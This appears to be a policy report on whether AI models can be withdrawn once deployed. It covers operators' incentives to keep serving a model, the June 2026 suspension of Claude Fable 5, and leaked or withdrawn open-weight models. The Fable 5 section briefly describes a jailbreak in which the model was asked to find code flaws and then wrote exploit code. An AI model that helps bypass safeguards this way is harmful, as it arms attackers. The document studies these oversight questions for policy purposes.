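When an operator gains more by running the model than by stopping, a fine can change that. For example, if an operator earns $10,000 by running the model, bears almost none of the harm and has a 5% chance of being caught, only a fine above $200,000 would deter it. Below that, the expected fine is less than the $10,000 it earns. If the chance of being caught rises to 20%, the fine need only exceed $50,000.

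Raising a fine also stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the operator can pay. An operator with $60,000 has no more to fear from a $200,000 fine than from a $60,000 one, so the chance of detection has to be above one in six to deter it. Fines deter operators even less when they hide their identity, as most of the shadow API services in the last section did.

In this example, paying 5,000 operators $10,000 each to stop would cost $50 million, far less than the $1 billion of harm. But if the weights are public, the offer would encourage new people to download the model and claim the money.

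Anomaly's review describes how the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, solved this problem. The treaty imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, and the sanctions took effect once a quorum had signed. The sanctions removed the advantage of staying out, and because of the quorum, each country knew it would not be giving up the chemicals alone. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, by contrast, applied to only 38 wealthy countries, so the others could benefit without cutting their own emissions, and the 38 had no assurance that the others would cut theirs.

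Anomaly thinks this account is incomplete, because the ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Substitutes matter for operators too. An operator that withdraws a model loses the difference in value between that model and the next best one it could offer. A host that sells thirty models may lose little by dropping one, while a company that has spent a year adapting its products to the model could lose a lot.

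### How sure operators must be of one another

In an assurance game, an operator has to judge the probability P that all the others will stop. Stopping pays when P × sH is greater than m, where sH is the operator's share of the harm and m is its earnings from the model. If the operator earns $10,000 and would bear $12,500 of the harm, P must be above 80%.

That condition is hard to meet in a large group. If 20 operators decide independently, each of the other 19 must be about 98.8% likely to stop for there to be an 80% chance that they all do. With 5,000 operators, each of the others would need to be about 99.996% likely to stop.

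*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) surveys laboratory experiments on games of this kind. In the best-known experiment, 14 to 16 players each chose a number from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice largely determined everyone's earnings. If all of them chose 7, each earned $1.30. If one player chose 1, that player earned $0.70 and anyone who had chosen 7 got $0.10. Over repeated rounds, the groups' choices quickly fell to the lowest number and stayed there. Pairs who kept the same partner reached the best outcome.

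Other results in the survey are more hopeful. In two-player games, coordination failure disappeared when both players could send messages beforehand, though it remained common when only one could. Larger rewards for the best outcome also helped. When the experimenters removed the penalty for choosing higher than the others, groups quickly converged on the best outcome. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it.

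For a couple of dozen cloud companies that may be right. They can talk to each other, they deal with each other year after year, and they could agree to a short suspension that ends if the others do not follow, so the first company to switch off would lose little. Thousands of strangers with copies on their own machines can do none of this. Operators also don't know one another's costs, unlike players who have a printed table of payoffs. Barbieri and Malueg found that when each participant knows only its own cost, even the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is inefficient.

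### Why real operators might hold out

The model so far gives each operator a known harm and a known profit. Real operators have other reasons to hesitate, and some of these change the result.

Operators may doubt the evidence. *The Closing Window* expects disagreement about how risky it would be to use a very capable model. This disagreement can defeat a withdrawal even if nobody is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when members of a group all want the common good but can each act alone on their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best for the group. Keeping a model online is such an action. If 20 well-meaning operators each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

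*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape this problem. An operator that sees 19 others have stopped should wonder whether it has misread the evidence. This helps only if the operator knows that the others have stopped and that they did so because of the evidence rather than on legal advice.

Operators may also keep running the model because their customers depend on it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports security software vendors' views on proposed US laws that would force developers to shut down dangerous models. Gary Barlet of Illumio said that a shutdown triggered too aggressively or without clear standards could do economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expected smaller companies to suffer most, since they tend to depend on the same few models. These are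 vendors' opinions, but customers do seem ill prepared. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. An operator that worries about its customers has to add their losses to m. For much the same reason, web browsers usually load a page when they cannot check whether its security certificate is still valid.

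Contracts can discourage or encourage withdrawal. A host that has promised its customers a minimum uptime may owe them refunds if it withdraws the model, which is why O'Brien and colleagues wanted exceptions for emergencies. A cloud company that got the weights under contract may owe the developer damages if it does not withdraw the model, which makes the contract a selective incentive in Olson's sense. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model usually has no comparable contract.

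Competition also gives operators a reason to hold out. Olson notes in his dictionary entry that when some firms restrict their output to raise the price, the firms that don't restrict theirs get the higher price too. Similarly, operators that keep running the model can gain customers from those that withdraw. Suppose a host earns $10,000 from the model with its machines half full, and would bear $12,500 of the harm. At the beginning, it has good reason to stop if the others do. But if it is the last host left and its competitors' customers fill the other half of its machines, it earns $20,000 and has more to gain by continuing. Withdrawing one operator at a time can thus turn a willing participant into a holdout. A common deadline would avoid this, as long as the operators trusted it.

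Many people who run their own copies earn no money from them. They may want privacy and independence, as well as support for neglected languages and research that others can reproduce. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the last two as benefits, though it argues against publishing the weights of the most capable models. A clinic that has adapted a model to its patients' language would lose a tool by switching it off and would not gain customers by keeping it, so an appeal to fair competition would give it no reason to switch off.

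Finally, operators cannot reliably check whether the others have stopped. They can test a public endpoint for the withdrawn model, with the errors described in the last section, but they cannot test a private copy. Checking that someone has deleted the weights is harder, and *The Closing Window* calls it an unsolved problem. Training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, as well as many versions saved during training, and the developer may try to extract the weights from secure hardware. Even a developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

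*The Closing Window* cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can overcome such distrust, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites. The inspectors visited known sites belonging to two governments. A few cloud companies could accept auditors on similar terms, but auditors would have no list of sites to visit for thousands of self-hosted copies.

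### Operators whose decisions are linked

The survival calculation assumed that operators decide independently and are equally likely to comply. Neither assumption is realistic, and dropping them can greatly raise or lower the result.

Shared suppliers make a complete shutdown more likely. Suppose the 5,000 operators all rent their machines from 20 clouds, 250 on each, and each cloud has a 99.9% chance of shutting down the model for all its customers. The average number of holdouts is still five, but the chance of having none rises from 0.7% to 98%, because holdouts now come in blocks of 250. This is a reason to direct the effort at suppliers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise relies on distribution platforms and deployers to monitor a model once its weights are public.

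For any given average chance of compliance, independent operators are most likely to all comply when they are equally willing. If 4,990 of the 5,000 are certain to comply and the other ten each have a 50% chance, the average is still 99.9%. But the chance that all 5,000 comply is one in 1,024, against about one in 150 when every operator is equally likely to comply. The 0.7% in the table is therefore the best case for independent operators with this average, and a few determined holdouts make the chance much lower.

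Operators also influence each other. A respected company that withdraws a model early can persuade others that the danger is real, while a large one that publicly refuses gives the rest an excuse to keep running it. Doubts can spread too. If the case against the model rests on one disputed test, half of the operators might reject it at once. National law also links decisions, since a court order can stop every host in one country and none in the next. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution in different jurisdictions.

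The calculation counts operators only on the day of the withdrawal. The outlook worsens over time, because an operator that stops may keep the file and start the model again later. Suppose that all 5,000 comply, but each has a one in 10,000 chance of restarting the model in any given month. Over a year, that means six restarts on average, and about a one in 400 chance of none.

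## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was switched off worldwide?

Claude Fable 5 was much easier to withdraw than an open-weight model. Anthropic had not published its weights, and customers reached it through Anthropic, three large cloud companies or the resellers that bought access from them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, but the company withdrew the model for all users. Anthropic and Amazon stopped serving it within about five hours of the order, and it stayed unavailable for nearly three weeks.

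### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, which went on general sale, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

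At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He wrote that the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or give it to any foreign person anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

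The order did not apply to Americans in the United States, but Anthropic cut them off as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. O'Brien and colleagues had listed serving only approved users as a milder step than shutdown, but a company can do that only if it knows who its users are. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

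### How the suspension spread

Anthropic announced the suspension at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's copy of the company's status notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) reported in *13th June 2026* that he could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. He then ran a script that sent a greeting to Anthropic's API about once a minute. The model last replied at 9:58 p.m., and the next request failed a minute later, so Fable 5 kept answering at least one customer for more than four and a half hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

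Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sold the model on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, and on Bedrock, AWS's own service for running AI models (AWS, 2026). Anthropic could close the first itself but needed AWS to close the second. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that at 9:26 p.m. AWS told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Lutnick had addressed his letter to Anthropic, so AWS was acting on Anthropic's request.

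Amazon had its own reasons to agree. It is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies the company with computing power, and Amazon researchers had written the report that prompted the order. Amazon could also offer customers Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5. Its loss from withdrawing the model (m in the last section) was small, and it could see that Anthropic was stopping too.

The suspension is less well documented on the other two clouds, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic promised on 30 June to re-enable access on both, which implies that both had cut it off but doesn't show when. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June and have no entry for its suspension in the three weeks that followed. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) noted that Microsoft made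 Claude generally available in Foundry on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still missing.

Resellers then lost their supply one after another. APIYI, which was supplied by AWS, stopped selling the model because AWS had (*claude-fable-5 supply paused*, 2026). GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, citing Anthropic's announcement. Two gateways also suspended access themselves. Vercel cited the government's order (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*), and LLM Gateway closed both of its routes to the model, through Anthropic and Bedrock (*Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*). The software company GitLab (*Duo*, 2026) and the web hosting company Netlify (Pingoru, *AI Gateway*, 2026) found that requests were failing.

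| Route | When it stopped, or first notice (Eastern time) | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 12 June, 9:59 p.m. for one tester | Error 404, with Opus 4.8 as the suggested replacement |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12 June, notice at 9:26 p.m. | A notice; at least some requests got error 500 |
| Google Cloud | Not in its release notes | Not recorded there |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not stated | Other Claude models still on offer |
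| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | A note on the launch announcement; other Claude models still on offer |
| APIYI | 12 June, 10:25 p.m. | Error 500 from Bedrock |
| Vercel | Undated notice | A notice that Vercel did not know if or when the model would return |
| LLM Gateway | Undated notice | Error 410: "deactivated and no longer available" |
| GitLab | 13 June | Fable 5 still in the menu, but an error for anyone who chose it |
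| Netlify | 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Failed requests |

The differences between these errors matter because software reacts differently to each one. Error 404 means the server cannot find what the program asked for, and 410 means it has been permanently removed. Error 500 means the server has failed, so many programs wait and try again. APIYI's customers got a 500 with advice to retry, although retrying could not have worked. GitLab's service had high error rates until its engineers removed Fable 5 from the product.

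Customers could also get the wrong explanation. LLM Gateway attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and did not mention the government. In an emergency, a customer who reads that might reasonably look for another supplier of the same model.

### Leftover access and false reports

After the first night, the available checks found the model switched off. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026), a monitor that sent requests to Anthropic's API and the gateway OpenRouter every five minutes, still listed it as suspended at its latest check. The monitor covered only those two routes, and a private service could have gone on advertising Fable 5. To supply the real model, it would have needed a working supplier or stolen weights. Judging by the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues tested, it could well have been selling a different model under the old name.

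Some reports wrongly claimed that the model had returned. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Restored With Identity Checks and Geo-Fencing* (2026) reported that access had resumed around 18 June, with identity checks and restrictions by nationality. It attributed this to Anthropic but noted that the link to the company's announcement was broken. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* (2026) repeated the claim and described developers' experiences with the supposedly restored model. By Anthropic's account, the controls remained in force until 30 June.

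Netlify caused a milder confusion by marking its incident "resolved" on 15 June, when the model was still off. Errors like these could seriously undermine a joint withdrawal, since an operator that stopped because the others did may start again if it reads that they have restarted.

### The return

The government allowed Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June it approved access for a set of US organisations, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Officials could review a short list of known organisations, but not Fable 5's anonymous public users.

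The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic reopened its own services the next day. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 3 2026* (2026) gives the time as 3:31 p.m., but Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), which reports the return, is timestamped 12:20 p.m.

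Bedrock was partly working even earlier. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, got an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Eastern on 1 July, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A request through Bedrock's US routing worked, but three attempts through its worldwide routing failed with the same error 500 that APIYI's customers had seen during the suspension. Users therefore could not tell from the error whether the model was still off or coming back.

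GitHub announced on 1 July that Copilot had the model again, according to a repost by traeai (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry returned soon after direct access through Anthropic.

When the product returned, it had a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

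### The probable legal basis

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on exporting sensitive goods and technology. He explains that the department can send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence, without the public consultation a new regulation would normally need (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

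The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter used the term for this, "deemed export", which explains how the order could cover Anthropic's foreign employees in America. He also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

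It is less clear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These fit the regulations best, since they are the technology itself. But a customer who uses an API never receives them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to repair the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions from a model for a cyberattack. Whether that justifies cutting off every foreign user depends on how well the model's filters work.
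- **Any use of the running model.** The regulations have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote access.

Bedrock complicates the first possibility. On 10 June, Classmethod had found that Bedrock offered Fable 5 in two regions, one in the United States and one in Sweden. If AWS kept a copy of the weights in Sweden, someone had exported that copy in the ordinary sense, but the listing alone does not prove that AWS kept one there.

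Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, so the episode did not settle how far the law reaches. The order had practical force because Anthropic could close its own service and ask its partners to do the same. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a similar point in the opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, arguing that an export control works only on something that exists in one place.

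### The disputed evidence

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a partner trusted by both sides had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could make a cyberweapon work. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

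Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement on the evening of the order. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that defenders use other public models for the same work every day. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Such code is more worrying than a list of flaws, although defenders also write it to check that a flaw is real.

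More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Krikorian also opposed the order, but concluded that nothing on the public record showed whether Anthropic or Sacks was right about the refusal. Anthropic says in its own post that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which would support the company's side.

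### What remained available without Fable 5

Anthropic repeated the reported tasks on other models. It says that many less capable models found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also says that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the results support its own position.

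If the results are right, suspending Fable 5 did almost nothing to prevent the behaviour in the report. Withdrawing a model removes only the abilities that people cannot get from the next best one. Here the alternatives were easy to get, and the government could not withdraw one of them, the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The repair has the same weakness, because requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could write the exploit. The change would help only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request, and Anthropic does not say in its account whether they do.

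The government could reply that the report was a warning about larger future jailbreaks. Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Such a jailbreak would give attackers much of what Mythos 5 can do, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The tests on weaker models covered only the tasks in the Amazon report, so they cannot rule out this danger.

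The gap between the best models may still have been narrow. Krikorian cites a cyberattack simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in three. A difference of one attempt in ten could easily be due to chance. He also notes that two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, came out at about the time of the ban. He argues that the ability was spreading, so an order against one company could at most delay the spread. He doesn't claim that the Chinese models equal Mythos. Meanwhile, defenders lose a tool for finding bugs. Mozilla's engineers had fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found in a single release of Firefox.

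Taken too far, though, the argument from substitutes would stop anyone from ever withdrawing a model, because each company could point to the others' models. The operators in the last section have the same problem with copies of one model. Solving it would require the government to treat all models with similar hacking skills alike, but it reportedly had no plans to restrict the others. A comparison with existing tools is also the first criterion in the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic has since begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

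### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

Earlier in 2026, the government had tried to stop some users from using Claude by restricting customers instead of the supplier. In February, Anthropic declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

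The Pentagon's label withdrew permission to use Claude within one group of organisations, but it did not switch off any copy of the model. Anthropic and the cloud companies could go on serving other customers, and Fable 5 went on sale to the public a few months later. Each organisation in the group had to find Claude in its own systems and stop using it, which is slow when Claude is built into another company's software and the customer may not know it is there. The June order required no such search, because Anthropic and its partners cut off access whether or not users knew which products depended on the model.

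The earlier dispute also lasted much longer. Rozenshtein calls the Pentagon's label legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court in mid-June. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic could see the order as part of a campaign to punish it. That suspicion could make a future withdrawal harder, since other operators would have to judge whether a government wanted a model stopped because the model was dangerous or because the government disliked its developer.

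## What happened when developers tried to take back downloaded weights?

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the public had no copy of its weights. Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the AI company Runway have each had a model whose weights were already on strangers' machines. Someone leaked the first two models described here, and the developers published the other four themselves and later took them down.

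### Two early leaks

Anyone can now download far better models than LLaMA and Miqu, but the two are still useful examples of what a developer can do about weights it never meant to publish.

Meta offered LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. A week later a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. The package held four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, even the largest takes up only 130 gigabytes.

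On 20 March a contractor wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf, claiming copyright in LLaMA. The letter (Meta (2023)) named one repository, or project folder, called llama-dl, and alleged that most of its forks infringed too. Forks are copies made with GitHub's own copying function, so GitHub knows which repository each one came from. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the whole group of 403 repositories. Meta would have had to find any freshly uploaded copies separately, because they would have had no such link to llama-dl.

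By then LLaMA had been public for about two and a half weeks. Vice reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also publicised a takedown notice about a user's LLaMA repository. Neither notice could stop the BitTorrent copies, which downloaders pass to one another. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The legal claim was also open to doubt. At least one opponent wanted to contest the notice, arguing that nobody can own copyright in a network trained on public data.

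Miqu, a model with 70 billion weights, appeared in January 2024, again through a link on 4chan. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time, in most tests that users ran. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected a publicity stunt by Mistral. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. He said the file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 (TechBriefly (2024)).

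Mistral presumably had a contract with that customer, but it did not bind the people who downloaded Miqu. A watermark may help show which customer leaked a file, but it does not stop the model from running. Mensch responded publicly by confirming the leak and hinting that Mistral had a better model coming.

### WizardLM-2, public for a few hours

Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on Monday 15 April 2024. Microsoft took it down within hours. The next day the team apologised, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. It said it was completing the test quickly (FavTutor). Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to the news site The Information, quoted by Slashdot.

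Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. However, the withdrawal may have held back the 70-billion-weight version, which Microsoft had left out of the first release. In *winner winner chicken dinner*, a discussion on the page of a re-uploaded copy, a commenter hoped that Microsoft would return and add it.

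Commercial hosts also kept the model. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept offering the model and published its own toxicity tests. It was open about what the model was but sold it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", a name that an investigator searching for WizardLM would have missed. Another host, DeepInfra, offered the smaller version, and its *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) page was still up in April 2026, two years after Microsoft had withdrawn the model.

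### Stable Diffusion 1.5, public for about two years

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 model that generates images from text. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, a huge index of online images used to train the model, contained links to child sexual abuse images. The Observatory also called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway kept the model on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, according to the ABC News article *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

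Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. Both accounts may be true, but Runway's gave other operators no reason to stop running the model, because Runway described it as old and did not mention abuse.

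A replacement page with the same model name was on Hugging Face by 7 September, nine days after the removal. Comfy Org, which makes software for running image models, uploaded a file whose hash matched Runway's (Comfy Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*). A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file gives a different one. Runway's old page showed only an error. When a user reported the error on Hugging Face's forum (aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*), the first suggestion was to use the replacement page.

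That page belongs to an account with one member. In November 2025 it showed 2.36 million where Hugging Face normally shows the past month's downloads. Another copy was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

### VibeVoice and Mage-Flow

Both recent cases involve Microsoft. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech by as many as four speakers. It released the weights of the largest version a day later. By 5 September Microsoft had removed the code, saying it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025)).

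The largest model disappeared from Hugging Face on 4 or 5 September, after its weights had been public for nine or ten days. By then, other users had saved the weights and the code. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page of a backup on a site for Python software, was written on 4 September and says that Microsoft had deleted the model earlier that day. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, the page of a mirror (a copy of the files kept at another address), gives 5 September.

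Microsoft first said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could be confident of that once the copies had spread, and Microsoft later removed the condition from its notice. It also left some models in the family online. In May 2026 its project page still linked to the 1.5-billion-weight version, which can also clone voices, although the online demonstration was marked as disabled.

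The largest version was also on a second hub, ModelScope, and the uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* on Hugging Face copied it from Microsoft's page there. By August 2026 there was also a compressed conversion, which produced 52 seconds of speech in about nine seconds in its maker's quick test on a gaming graphics card (Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*).

AEmotion Studio says Microsoft's safeguards are built into the weights and remain in AEmotion's mirror. It lists a spoken notice that AI made the recording, an inaudible watermark, and a log of users' requests. The log, at least, cannot be built into the weights, because a file of weights cannot record requests.

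Mage-Flow, an image model with 4 billion weights, came out on 22 July 2026 (ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026)). Microsoft later removed it from Hugging Face, and a user then uploaded a saved copy there (M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*). The user dates the removal to around 30 July but gives no reason for it, and promises to delete the copy if a rights holder asks.

M-vdBerg supplies checksums, which are codes like Comfy Org's hashes. Downloaders can use them to check that their file matches M-vdBerg's, but not that M-vdBerg's file matches Microsoft's, because the field for Microsoft's original version number still holds the template's placeholder text. Removing the original makes it harder for users to notice that someone has tampered with a mirror.

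| Model | Time public before the first known removal | Who removed it | Copies elsewhere | Later availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | About two and a half weeks after the leak | GitHub, at Meta's request | Before the request | Probably still available over BitTorrent |
| Miqu | No removal known | Nobody known | Already a leaked copy | Probably still available |
| WizardLM-2 | Hours | Microsoft | Saved within hours | Smaller version on a commercial host in April 2026 |
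| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About two years | Runway | Replacement page within nine days | On Hugging Face in August 2026 |
| VibeVoice, largest version | Nine or ten days | Microsoft | Backup by the day of removal | Compressed copy on Hugging Face in August 2026 |
| Mage-Flow | About a week | Microsoft | Saved before removal | Mirror on Hugging Face after the removal |

### Why each tool stops at the host

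Microsoft and Runway could delete their own pages without anyone's consent. To get someone else's copy taken down, a developer can try using copyright, the licence or the hosting site's rules.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, a rights holder can send a website a copyright notice saying that a user has posted protected material without permission (GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy*). A website that promptly removes the material is generally not liable for what the user did, so it has a strong reason to comply. Companies seem to have rarely used these notices against models. Hugging Face publishes the notices it receives, and by June 2024 its index to three years of them was only 742 bytes long, enough for a handful of entries (Hugging Face's *takedown-notices*).

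Copyright works better against leaks than against models that a developer published on purpose. Meta could say that nobody had permission to share LLaMA, but Microsoft had released VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files and has no clause for withdrawing that permission. AEmotion Studio relies on these terms, and the uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* invites any rights holder who reads the licence differently to send Hugging Face a complaint. Microsoft's documentation limits both models to research, but the MIT licence contains no such limit.

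Other licences give the developer more control. The one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 forbids a list of harmful uses, so someone who breaks it can lose the right to use the model. The developer would still have to identify that person and go to court. Losing a licence is unlikely to deter someone making illegal images in private.

A hub can also remove models that break its own rules, without any copyright claim. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short time before deletion. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. A common deadline helps hosting companies stop together (see the earlier section on collective action), but announcing it publicly also gives everyone else time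 to save a copy.

Removing a model's hub page stops new downloads from that address, so a program that downloads the model whenever it starts on a new machine will fail until someone changes the address. None of these tools disables a copy that someone already has. In August 2025, OpenAI warned in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access after release.

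### Does removal still reduce use?

Removing the original page could still matter a great deal, because most people use the source that their software or a tutorial points to, and few look for a mirror. If better models then replace the withdrawn one, the remaining copies may hardly matter within a year or two.

Mage-Flow is some evidence for this. When M-vdBerg's mirror was new, no commercial host connected to Hugging Face offered it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also supports the second half of the argument. It says that a better or more efficient model usually appears well within a year, and that much of the apparent demand for models from before 2023 comes from outdated software. For example, the automatic tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, still download a small old model from Meta.

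Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best available test, and it shows the opposite. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 2.8%. A model called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4%, and another with "archive" added to the name came fifth with 1.1%, so together they had a larger share than DeepSeek-R1. The ranking does not list owners, but these are almost certainly the re-uploads, because Runway's page dated from 2022 and would not have qualified.

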